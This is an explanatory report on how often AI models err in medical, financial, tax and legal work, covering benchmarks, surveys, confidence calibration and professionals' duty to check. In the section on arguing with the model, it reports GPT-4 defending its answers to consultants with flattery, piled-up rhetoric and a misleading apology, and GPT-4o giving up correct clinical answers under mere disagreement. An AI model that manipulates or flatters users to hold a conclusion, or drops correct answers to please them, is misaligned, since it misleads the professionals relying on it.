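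Medical tests of language models usually describe patients in a clinician's words. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, examined what happens when patients describe their own cases. They took 1,000 cases from medical licensing exam questions and had a model write three versions of each: a clinical summary, an account by a patient under financial strain, and an account by a patient who speaks in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphors. Another model checked that each version kept every original fact.

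Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) chose the wrong answer 36.5% of the time from the clinical summaries and 46.2% of the time from the patients' accounts, an increase of about 26%. All twelve did worse with the patients' accounts.

In one case, the clinical summary said that a man with dementia had no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease. In the cultural retelling, he said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of the 11 diagnosed Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations.

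Style may not be the only cause of the drop, because the patients' accounts were also more than twice as long as the clinical summaries, and the researchers generated them with a setting that makes text more varied. But scores fell by about as much with shorter accounts as with longer ones. In 84 cases, the financial-strain version happened to include the entire original text, and the models still did 6.8 points worse than with the clinical summary.

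Larger models may be less sensitive to wording. Within this group, the drop in performance did not shrink with size, but the largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Wu and colleagues tested leading models, and all of them did worse on variants of the cases than on the originals. Those variants changed case details rather than the patient's voice, so the results are only indirect evidence about sensitivity to wording.

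A clinic that pastes patients' messages into a model should therefore not rely on an error rate from exam questions. Asking the models to ignore the patient's style barely helped. Having them first rewrite the account as a clinical summary reduced the loss of accuracy by about half, but 34% of the rewritten patient accounts included an age that the patient had not given as a number. Those ages were off by a median of eight years.

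### Physicians with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six of the NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The score rose with appropriate actions and fell with harmful ones, and a severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one.

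Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI. The improvement was modest, partly because some never used it. Those who did use it had a larger advantage, but they may also have been better doctors or had easier cases, so the comparison between the randomised groups is more reliable.

This is good evidence that AI can reduce errors in written plans for difficult outpatient cases. The study did not follow patients, and it does not show whether a busy doctor in a clinic would benefit as much.

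Physicians with AI still scored lower than many of the models did alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the model per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, they would have beaten both their own scores and GPT-5.4's in those conversations. The physicians had thought of things the model missed, which would have been lost if the model had replaced them.

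## Financial and accounting work: what is measured and what is missing

Analysts can check many of a model's financial answers exactly, unlike treatment plans, about which physicians often disagree. For example, a company's revenue for last year is a single number in a filing. But each number is used to calculate others, so one misread figure can make most of a report wrong even if every formula in it is right.

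### One wrong input

Suppose an analyst asks a model what a company's shares are worth. The model uses a common shortcut, multiplying the company's annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of operating profit) by 10, subtracting the debt and dividing by the number of shares. The company's EBITDA was $120 million over the past year, and it has 30 million shares. It owes $450 million in loans and has a $150 million pension shortfall, which the analyst counts as debt.

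The company's latest filing covers only nine months, and the model could mistake the $90 million earned in that period for a full year's earnings. The pension shortfall appears as 150,000 in a note that gives figures in thousands. If the model reads this as $150,000 instead of $150 million, it understates the shortfall by a factor of 1,000.

| Reading of the filing | EBITDA | Value of the business | Debt | Value per share |
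|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $120m | $1,200m | $600m | $20 |
| Nine months taken for a year | $90m | $900m | $600m | $10 |
| Thousands taken for dollars | $120m | $1,200m | $450m | $25 |
| Both mistakes | $90m | $900m | $450m | $15 |

The first mistake makes EBITDA 25% too low but halves the share value, because the debt stays the same. When the model makes both mistakes, they partly cancel, and $15 looks more believable than $10. The arithmetic is right in every row, so redoing it would not reveal the mistakes, and the analyst has to open the filing. If the model had instead read the 150,000 as millions, the company would owe more than $150 billion and the error would be obvious.

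A sample question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* shows how easily this could happen with real accounts. It asks whether the health insurer Centene owed its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates on some plans if they spend less than 85% of premiums on care. In 2020 Centene spent $86.3 billion of its $100.1 billion in premiums on care, or 86.2%. A model that divided by its premium *and service* revenue of $103.8 billion would get 83.1% and could conclude that Centene had fallen below the minimum.

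### Vals AI's finance tests

Vals AI, which compared legal products with lawyers, also runs several tests of general models on financial work. Finance Agent v2 has 927 questions about public companies, written at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst, and the company calculates scores from 450 that it keeps private. Tax Agent Bench has 193 private questions, mostly on US corporate tax. In the Excel Modeling Benchmark, models build spreadsheets that would take an expert at least five hours.

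| Test and date | Best score | Best share fully correct | Best score in easiest category | Best score in hardest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2, October 29 | 65.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 55.8% | 84.8% (earnings analysis) | 34.5% (financial modelling) |
| Tax Agent Bench, September 4 | 77.6% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 49.2% | 88.0% (calculations) | 71.1% (disputes and precedents) |
| Excel Modeling Benchmark, October 20 | 76.7% (Claude Fable 5.1) | – | 88% (data summaries) | 70% (buyouts and cash-flow valuations) |

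These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Vals AI has since replaced the finance and Excel tests with updated versions.

The best scores include partial credit, so subtracting them from 100 doesn't give an error rate. In the finance and tax tests, experts wrote a list of checks for each question and marked some as essential. An answer that fails an essential check scores zero. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 77.6% on tax, so at most 22.4% of its answers failed an essential check. But 50.8% failed at least one of the checks, which averaged about 24 per question, so a tax adviser who relied on the model would probably have to add something to about half its answers.

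Many of the misses are omissions. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest tax answers and had the lowest share fully correct, 20.7%. Vals AI thinks this is because its answers leave out required points rather than get them wrong.

Some of the checks are debatable. One public question is whether a tax credit for business partners is refundable in New York and California. Twelve of 18 models scored zero, and 11 of those 12 failed the same essential check, on how New York treats a partner who receives credits from several businesses. The question doesn't mention such partners, so some of the zeros may reflect a demanding rubric more than bad advice. If the point did matter to a client, asking a second model would often not have helped, because most models missed it.

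Models also do the grading. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grade the finance test, which also ranks those companies' models. Grading errors should be fairly low, as in the MKA study, because the correct figures are written down. Narrow leads mean little because the samples are small. The margin of error for the share fully correct is about 5 percentage points on the finance test and 7 on the tax test.

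The Excel results come closest to measuring the problem in the share valuation. When Claude Fable 5.1 built a workbook from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numbers. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, but its result is wrong if any of those cells is wrong. If each formula had an independent 89% chance of being right, a number that depended on four of them would be right about 63% of the time. This explains the gap only roughly, because misread inputs also contribute. All but a few models did worst on cash-flow valuations and leveraged buyouts (purchases made largely with borrowed money), where the calculations form one long chain.

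One misread figure near the start of a workbook can make dozens of later cells wrong, and correcting it can fix them all. So a 36% failure rate on number checks doesn't mean the model made 36 separate mistakes in every 100 numbers. The number of original mistakes per workbook would be more useful to an analyst than the share of wrong cells, because it is closer to the amount of repair work.

### Other tests and the work they leave out

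Some newer tests are designed to separate these original mistakes from their consequences. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the financial AI company Rogo, built BigFinanceBench, which has 928 research tasks. Its rubrics split each derivation into steps that a grader can check separately, including the choice of source, period and accounting definition. A grader could then see whether a wrong share value came from the nine-month figure or from the pension note.

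*BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead draws its 28,860 questions from real users' queries about Chinese and American shares. That many questions would make the sampling error very small, and the mix is closer to ordinary use than a set written to be difficult.

Tests of tax work also differ in the tasks they set. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models all the information for a tax return and had them calculate the result. It concluded that accurate returns still required conventional tax software, which applies fixed rules. Those models are now old, and calculation was the easiest category in Tax Agent Bench a year later, but the two tests use different tasks. Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, wrote 55 synthetic tax-return cases for its TaxLab test. The cases cover 63 tax issues, and a certified accountant reviewed every case. The test withholds some facts at the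 start, much as a client might forget to mention a second job.

Complete research reports are harder to grade than single answers. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a vendor's guide for buyers, cites a test in which professional analysts' reports scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and AI reports scored 2.31.

A high score on an old test also doesn't show that a model is reliable. Vals AI retired two of its tests because performance had "saturated", meaning that the tests no longer separated the leading models well. Yet the best model had reached only 80% on *TaxEval* and 73% on *CorpFin*, which covers long credit agreements.

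Vendors publish scores too. *We Scored 100% on the Finance Benchmark. Here's What That Actually Means* (Grosser, 2026) reports a perfect score for the spreadsheet product Sourcetable on a Vals finance test, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.5. The test was probably an older and easier version than Finance Agent v2, since the newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 51.5% on v2. The *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026) reports an F1 score of 84.2 for a mortgage company's assistant, against 71.4 for Claude 4.5 alone. F1 combines the share of the assistant's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found, so it isn't an error rate either.

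The Vals tests leave out much professional work. Finance Agent v2 includes only questions with a single unambiguous answer, which excludes judgements such as whether a struggling company can survive another year or whether a cost is really a one-off. It also relies on public filings, while an accountant often starts with a client's incomplete ledger and receipts. None of the three Vals tests above includes auditing a company's accounts. Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, argues that recent failures at large firms strengthen concerns about AI in auditing.

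### Saturn's 57%

Saturn, a company that sells technology to financial advisers, announced in September 2026 that AI models gave wrong answers to financial questions 57% of the time. It asked 18 popular models 121 questions, five times each, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). On the harder questions, the models were wrong 88% of the time on average.

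The study collected 10,890 answers, but they are far from independent. Repeating a question mostly shows whether a model is consistent, and different models often fail on the same questions. In the worst case, the study is as precise as a sample of 121 answers, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

The mix of questions matters more. If half of them were hard, the models must have got about 26% of the others wrong. Someone who asked a hard question only one time in ten would then get a wrong answer about 32% of the time, not 57%. The error rate also depends heavily on what Saturn counted as wrong, such as whether a correct answer failed if it left out a tax allowance. A similar choice greatly changed the error rate in Fox and colleagues' study of medical scribes.

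Saturn has an obvious interest in showing that people shouldn't replace their adviser with a chatbot, but its result is still a good reason for the public to be careful when asking chatbots hard questions. The result is poor evidence about the tool a particular professional uses, because that tool's error rate could be far from the average over 18 models.

### Surveys of finance professionals

Another figure from that month comes from Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams and surveyed its users. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past year. The title overstates this result, since some of those errors may never have left the firm. Of the 62%, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", so they were guessing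 about errors that nobody had found. The rest, about a third of all respondents, may have known of a particular error, but several of them could work at the same firm and have the same error in mind.

Even if every answer were right, the survey couldn't show how often a document contains an error. Suppose each respondent's team sends *n* documents a year, each with an independent chance *r* of carrying an AI error past review. Then 62% of teams will have had at least one such error when

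1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.62

| Documents per team per year | Error rate that fits the survey |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 52 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The same answer therefore fits error rates that differ by a factor of about 200.

Other surveys have the same limitation. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or outsiders. An audit finding is firmer evidence than a suspicion, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the 84% who trust AI's accuracy, because an executive can know of one error and still think the tool is usually right. In a survey of British accountants reported by TechRound with comments from the software vendor Dext, 31% said they saw AI-related errors every week. That figure depends partly on how many clients each accountant has, since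 one with 300 will see more errors than one with 30 even if the clients are equally careless. The accountants also said that businesses often discover a mistake only when the tax authority writes to them.

### What happened at the largest accounting firms

In September 2026, the trade magazine Accounting Today examined how accountants control these errors. In *False info, real problems*, Gaetano (2026) wrote that hallucinations remain "untamed by even the world's largest accounting firms". In a companion article, Gaetano described accountants as treating hallucinations mainly as a governance problem and secondarily as a technical one, with human review essential. This approach is sensible, but requiring review doesn't show how many errors the reviewers catch.

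One example of failed review is a report on the benefits of AI agents that KPMG published in October 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found fabricated material and garbled citations in the report. KPMG withdrew it (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). Checking all 45 citations at five minutes each would have taken less than four hours.

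A month after that article, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reported fake footnotes and invented sources in PwC's Middle East reports. One of the web addresses ended in "chatgpt.com". Constantin counted PwC as the fourth of the Big Four accounting firms to be caught. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its fee for a government report after an academic found invented references in it.

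Outsiders could find these errors because the reports were public and false footnotes are easy to check. They can't see valuations that firms send privately to clients, and a nine-month profit labelled as annual is much harder to spot than a nonexistent source. The known cases therefore show very little about errors in the figures, which are what most of the firms' clients pay for.

### Rates that firms could calculate

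Finance firms can measure their own error rates more easily than most, because their staff already check AI-generated work. In the Macabacus survey, 85% of respondents spent at least half an hour checking such work before it went to a client. If reviewers recorded what they corrected and whether the error was serious, the firm would have most of the data it needs. A program could do part of the checking, since American public companies file their accounts in a machine-readable format.

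A firm with 40 accountants who each review five AI drafts a week would review 10,000 drafts in 50 weeks. If they found serious errors in 1% of the drafts, the margin of error would be only 0.2 percentage points. If the drafts were split equally among ten types of work, the margin for each type would be about 0.6 points. The firm would also need a second person to recheck a random sample, because the first reviewer's count leaves out any errors they missed.

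Rivet, an accounting firm with just over 40 accountants and its own AI software, publishes results from TaxBench, which scores models on tasks from the firm's own practice. The results include an estimate of how likely a model is to succeed on every one of several attempts. This is a demanding measure, since a model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row if the attempts are independent. The scores are for models working alone, so to learn how often its clients receive a wrong tax return, Rivet would have to count errors in the returns its accountants had already approved.

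## How professionals judge answers that sound certain

An accountant who approves a tax return or a lawyer who signs a memo has to decide how closely to check it. Readers usually decide partly by how sure the writer sounds. This works fairly well with colleagues but badly with language models. Questioning the model is also much less reliable than reading the source.

### What a confident tone is worth

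Suppose the lawyer gets limitation memos from a junior colleague, and one memo in ten has a wrong filing date. The junior often knows when she is out of her depth, so she sounds certain in 80% of the memos she gets right but only 30% of those she gets wrong. A model with the same error rate sounds certain almost every time:

| Writer | Sounds certain when right | Sounds certain when wrong | Chance that a certain memo is wrong | Chance that a hesitant memo is wrong |
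|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior colleague | 80% | 30% | 4% | 28% |
| Model | 98% | 95% | 9.7% | 22% |

The numbers are invented. For the junior, the chance that a memo that sounds certain is wrong is (0.1 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 4%. If the lawyer reads the model's memo the way she reads the junior's, she will think the risk is 4% when it is nearly 10%. The model's hesitation is still a useful warning, but it hesitates in only about 2% of its memos.

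Detail misleads a professional in a similar way. A junior who gives a volume and page number has probably looked at the decision, but a model can produce both without access to it. Smooth writing may itself make an answer more convincing. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* cites a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, who found that people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to process.

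Some lawyers also misunderstood what kind of tool they were using. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly told courts that they hadn't known AI could make things up, or that they had thought of it as a database like Westlaw, which can be incomplete but doesn't invent decisions.

### How well readers spot wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can judge a model's answers from the text alone. They recruited 301 people online. In the first experiment, participants read a question and a model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it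 gave to possible replies. Users don't normally see those probabilities.

Readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the AUROC scores show (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect):

| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice exams | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
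| PaLM 2, multiple-choice exams | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Suppose 10% of a tool's answers are wrong and the lawyer has time to check one in five. If she chose answers at random, she would catch 20% of the errors. If she chose the answers she trusted least, and her judgment was as good as these readers', she would catch about 29%, assuming that confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width. If she chose using the trivia model's internal confidence, she would catch about 54%.

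In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. The model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of its internal confidence, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers responded strongly to the wording. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be chance. The length of the lawyer's three-page memo may therefore reassure her without helping her judge whether it is right.

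The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree, such as a "not sure" explanation for a low-confidence answer. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better. However, nobody in the study used a tool that worked this way. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate in the matched subset. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. A lawyer who can look up the statute should benefit more.

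The models are old, and most participants were not experts in the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Experts should do better in their own fields, but they often use a research tool because they don't know the answer.

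The overestimate is also large partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models were therefore wrong more often than participants had reason to expect. This choice of questions explains much less of the low AUROC, because a wide range of difficulty should make wrong answers easier to pick out.

### Confident mistakes about Indian contract law

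*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three newer products on 60 contract disputes in early 2026: ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity's free search product and the version of Meta AI in WhatsApp. The researchers based the disputes mostly on established cases but removed names, dates and places so that the products could not simply recognise the cases. Each product had to give a definitive verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

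The last ten disputes concerned a 2018 amendment that made Indian courts more likely to order a party to perform a contract. John and colleagues also calculated a *high-confidence error rate*, the share of all 60 answers that were wrong and had a confidence of 9 or 10.

| Product | Correct, first 50 disputes | Correct, last 10 | Average confidence | High-confidence errors | Share of errors with confidence of 9 or 10 (derived) |
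|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46 | 7 | 9.4 | 4 (6.7%) | 57% |
| Perplexity | 40 | 6 | 8.8 | 9 (15.0%) | 64% |
| Meta AI | 36 | 5 | 9.1 | 19 (31.7%) | 100% |

Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or 10 for all its wrong answers. Its average confidence was also higher than Perplexity's, although it got fewer disputes right. A lawyer choosing between the two by how sure they sounded would have picked the less accurate one.

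The high-confidence error rate is different from the share of confident answers that were wrong. Calculating that share requires the number of confident answers, which the published results don't include. But the share was at least 7% for ChatGPT, 16% for Perplexity and 32% for Meta AI, which are the figures if every correct answer had a 9 or 10.

In one dispute, a seller broke a contract and the buyer hired somebody else without giving notice, then sued for the cost. The amended statute requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity invented a seven-day "cure period". In another dispute, Meta AI answered, with a confidence of 10, as if it were settled whether the amendment applied to older contracts. India's Supreme Court had ruled on this in 2022 but recalled its judgment in 2024.

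John and colleagues suspect that decades of older judgments outweigh the amendment in the models' training text. This is plausible, and it would be a real case of the same kind of error as the outdated limitation period that a model gives with 95% probability. But they could not see inside the products to check. All three products had also been getting worse over the earlier groups of disputes, and only ten disputes were about the amendment, so a few unusually hard ones could explain much of the drop.

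The instructions may have raised the confidence scores and discouraged the products from admitting that the law is unsettled. They told each product to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. The researchers acknowledge this pressure. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for ChatGPT's high-confidence error rate is wide, from about 2% to 16%. None of the three products is designed specifically for legal work.

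The second question in the paper's title is whether students know when legal AI is wrong. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about their habits but did not show them any wrong answers, so the survey did not measure how many errors they would catch. Seventy-nine per cent said they had come across a fake citation, and 53% said they only "sometimes" cross-checked AI's answers. Eighty-two per cent knew that filing invented cases could put them in contempt of court, and 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

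Students who had seen several fake citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The researchers suggest that a bad experience teaches students to check, though they accept that they can't establish this from a survey taken at one time. The checking could easily have come first, since a student who never looks up citations will rarely discover a fake one. In that case, some of the students who reported no fake citations had missed them.

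### Arguing with the model

A reader who doubts an answer will often challenge the model before checking a law report. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 people at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) challenged GPT-4's answers while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers, from MIT, Harvard and Warwick, recorded 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the tactics in the replies.

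When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other supporting material. If the consultant kept pushing, the replies became apologetic and flattering but kept the same conclusion. Later replies combined more and more kinds of argument, including claims of credibility and appeals to partnership. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised "for the confusion" and then told the consultant that they did not seem to have provided any financial data.

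The study is good evidence that a long, polite defence doesn't mean the model has checked anything. It is weaker evidence about harm, because Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong answer as a result. Some of the tactics are also what an honest analyst would do, such as showing the calculation when somebody asks for a justification.

The blogger Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The first objection is fair. BCG described the problem-solving task in its larger experiment as having a "right" answer, but this would answer the second objection only if that was the brand task. The number of participants is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244, which may be the larger group that the 72 came from.

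Other models change correct answers too easily under pressure. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), researchers challenged GPT-4o's correct clinical decisions for ten turns without offering new information. Simply disagreeing made it change its answer at some point in 22.7% of cases, though it usually changed back. Naming a particular wrong answer caused fewer changes, but they lasted longer, and GPT-4o ended up wrong about 16% of the time. The first change typically came in the fourth to sixth turn.

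If a legal tool gave in as often, a lawyer couldn't learn much from whether it stood firm or backed down when challenged. Suppose it gets 950 of 1,000 filing dates right. If the lawyer repeatedly disputed every date, the tool would abandon about 216 of the right ones at some point. Even if it also abandoned all 50 wrong ones, about four in five of its changes would replace a correct date.

Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat, which is sound advice. Walsh also recommends running separate AI "judges" to criticise the output, but these may repeat the model's errors, so a lawyer still has to read the statute.

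### Trusting too much and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The BCG experiment, which included 758 consultants, gives evidence of it among professionals. The researchers chose one business problem because they expected GPT-4 to mislead anyone who relied on it completely. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve that problem correctly than consultants without it. Harvard Business School first released the study as a working paper in 2023. The school's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that the research was formally published this March, but the model in it is now very old.

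A better model makes fewer errors, but it can also make people worse at finding them, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A lawyer who has checked 200 correct filing dates in a row is in much the same position as someone searching for the rarer tools, although reading a statute is different from searching an image.

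In an invented example, a firm's old tool gets 1 filing date in 50 wrong and its lawyers catch 90% of the errors, so 1 date in 500 is wrong when it reaches a client. A new tool gets 1 in 200 wrong. If the lawyers then check less carefully and catch half of the errors, 1 date in 400 is wrong when it reaches a client, which is worse than before. The firm would see fewer errors in its reviews and probably conclude that its work had improved.

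The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports that some public defenders considered misleading summaries and wrong interpretations harder to detect than obvious citation errors. Time spent on a draft isn't necessarily spent comparing it with its sources. Steven Howe worked on the *Farris* brief for six hours, and its false quotations remained.

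The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a useful tool after seeing it make a mistake. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran experiments in which participants chose whether to stake a bonus on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The experiments used statistical forecasts, so they don't show how strongly lawyers react to a chatbot's fake citation.

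One mistake is usually weak evidence of how often a tool is wrong. Suppose the lawyer's starting estimate carries the same weight as having seen one error in 200 answers. If she then finds one error in her first ten, her new estimate is 2/210, or just under 1%. That is nearly double the old estimate and a good reason to check more, but not to give up the tool unless the alternative is better. In Vals AI's 2025 study, the lawyers scored lower for accuracy than the AI products did.

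People can also waste a tool's good output without rejecting it outright. When consultants in the BCG experiment thought up new products, about 90% did better with GPT-4. The BCG Henderson Institute found that they gained the most when they did not try to improve its output. In Wu and colleagues' trial, physicians left many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions out of their plans. Telling consultants to be more sceptical in general would have helped them with the misleading business problem but probably hurt them with the creative task.

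### The duty to check

Professional rules make the lawyer responsible for the memo whatever tool she used. Legal Futures' *AI and the solicitor's duty of competence* summarises the American Bar Association's position as a duty to understand, supervise and verify what AI tools produce. The association's main statement on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512 from July 2024, says that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

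The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, takes a similar approach. Its June 2026 guidance, *Effective supervision*, requires "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" for AI-assisted work, and an authorised person must keep ultimate responsibility. The guidance does not specify how much of an AI tool's output to check, but its advice on supervising people applies fairly well to AI tools. A supervisor may need some awareness of every file in high-risk work, while a small sample may be enough for standardised, low-risk work. A trainee needs more checking than someone with a long record of doing similar work well.

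The sample should also include work that nobody has asked the supervisor to look at. The SRA illustrates why with a fictional firm whose paralegals advised clients from a template. When a housing developer changed its leases, nobody updated the template, and the supervising partner looked at files only when a paralegal asked about a tricky question. The firm gave wrong advice for more than five years. A model that gives an outdated limitation period could cause the same problem, because its answers would look routine.

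The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from August, calls for a "proportionate, risk-based approach" to AI in general but is stricter about material that goes to court. It tells solicitors to be assured that all the authorities they cite are genuine and relevant and support the argument, so checking only a sample of citations is not enough.

Checking everything uses up much of the time saved. Suppose the lawyer would need five hours to research and write the limitation memo herself. The model drafts it in a minute, but she then spends an hour and a half reading the statute and the four decisions, an hour checking the other claims and an hour looking for missing rules. She saves an hour and a half instead of nearly five hours, so checking uses up about 70% of the saving.

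Skipping the check can pass the work to someone else. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* reports that redoing poor AI-generated work costs $9 million a year. That figure is hard to interpret without the size of the company, but the objection to checking is also incomplete if it counts only the time the first user saves.

### Checking in proportion when the error rate is unknown

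The better reply to the objection is that the lawyer doesn't have to check every statement equally, because the error rate above which a check pays for itself differs enormously within one memo. With invented costs, and assuming that she catches 90% of errors, the thresholds are as follows:

| Statement | Cost of a check | Loss if wrong | Checking pays above | Correct answers in a row needed to stop |
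|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing date | $60 | $50,000 | 1 in 750 | about 2,250 |
| Holding of a cited decision | $30 | $20,000 | 1 in 600 | about 1,800 |
| Client's company history | $10 | $200 | 1 in 18 | about 53 |
| Page number in an internal memo | $5 | $50 | 1 in 9 | about 26 |

An unknown error rate is a reason to check more at first, because a new tool, like a new trainee, has no track record. Within a few weeks, the lawyer could have enough evidence to stop checking company histories, though she may never have enough to stop checking filing dates. Proportionate review would save her most of the time she spends on minor details, but very little of the time she spends on the statute and the decisions. If she will cite the memo's authorities in court, she has to check them regardless of what is in the last column.

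She should choose part of her sample at random rather than pick only answers that look doubtful. Readers' suspicion, with an AUROC of about 0.59, is only slightly better than chance (0.5) at separating wrong answers from right ones, and a sample of suspicious answers can't give an unbiased error rate for the rest. She can still check anything that looks wrong, but she should count those results separately from the random sample.

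The table also depends on her catching 90% of errors. If boredom reduces that to 50%, a $60 check of a filing date pays only when more than about 1 date in 417 is wrong, and a run of apparently correct answers proves much less. A firm can measure how many errors its lawyers catch by planting false dates in a few practice memos. Planting errors more often might also keep the lawyers alert, as in the image search, but the firm would need a reliable way to remove every false date it planted before a memo reached a client.

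## Why sellers disclose little, and what the rules require

A lawyer could decide what to check far more easily if the vendor of her AI tool told her how often it gets filing dates wrong. Most vendors don't disclose this, and the law seldom requires them to, although a well-known economic argument implies that good vendors would do so voluntarily.

### Why silence should not last

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers should find it hard to stay silent about quality. Suppose three vendors sell research tools that are wrong 1%, 3% and 8% of the time. A lawyer would pay $300 a month for a perfect tool and $10 less for each percentage point of error. If no vendor publishes its error rate, she can only assume the average, 4%, so she would pay $260 for any of them.

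The vendor with the 1% tool can publish its rate and charge $290. The lawyer then knows that a silent vendor has either the 3% tool or the 8% one, so she expects 5.5% and pays $245. Now the vendor with the 3% tool also has a reason to publish:

| Vendors still silent | Error rate the lawyer expects | Price of a silent vendor's tool | Best silent vendor's gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3% and 8% | 4% | $260 | $30 |
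| 3% and 8% | 5.5% | $245 | $25 |
| 8% | 8% | $220 | $0 |

Eventually, the lawyer can infer the worst vendor's error rate from its failure to publish one. This only works if vendors can't get away with publishing false rates, and it depends on several other assumptions that fit professional AI tools badly.

### Why it lasts anyway

Measuring an error rate costs money. If it cost $27 per seat per month, the 1% vendor would still publish its rate, but the 3% vendor would not, because it would gain only $25. Boyan Jovanovic published a general version of this result in 1982. Cost is a weak reason for a large company not to publish, though. Checking 1,800 answers at $60 each would cost $108,000 and easily distinguish these three tools. A vendor that gained $30 per seat per month would recover that in a year with 300 seats, or 1,200 if it ran the test four times a year. A start-up might not have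 that many customers, but LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters presumably have far more.

A bigger problem is that buyers can't compare one vendor's figure with another's. Westlaw's research tool hallucinated on 33% of the Stanford queries. Thomson Reuters, which makes the tool, replied with a previously undisclosed internal error rate of 10%, according to *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), whose authors include some of the Stanford testers. At $10 a month per percentage point, the 23-point gap is worth $230 a month, more than three times the difference between the best and worst tools in the example. Different questions may explain the gap, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how the company built its test.

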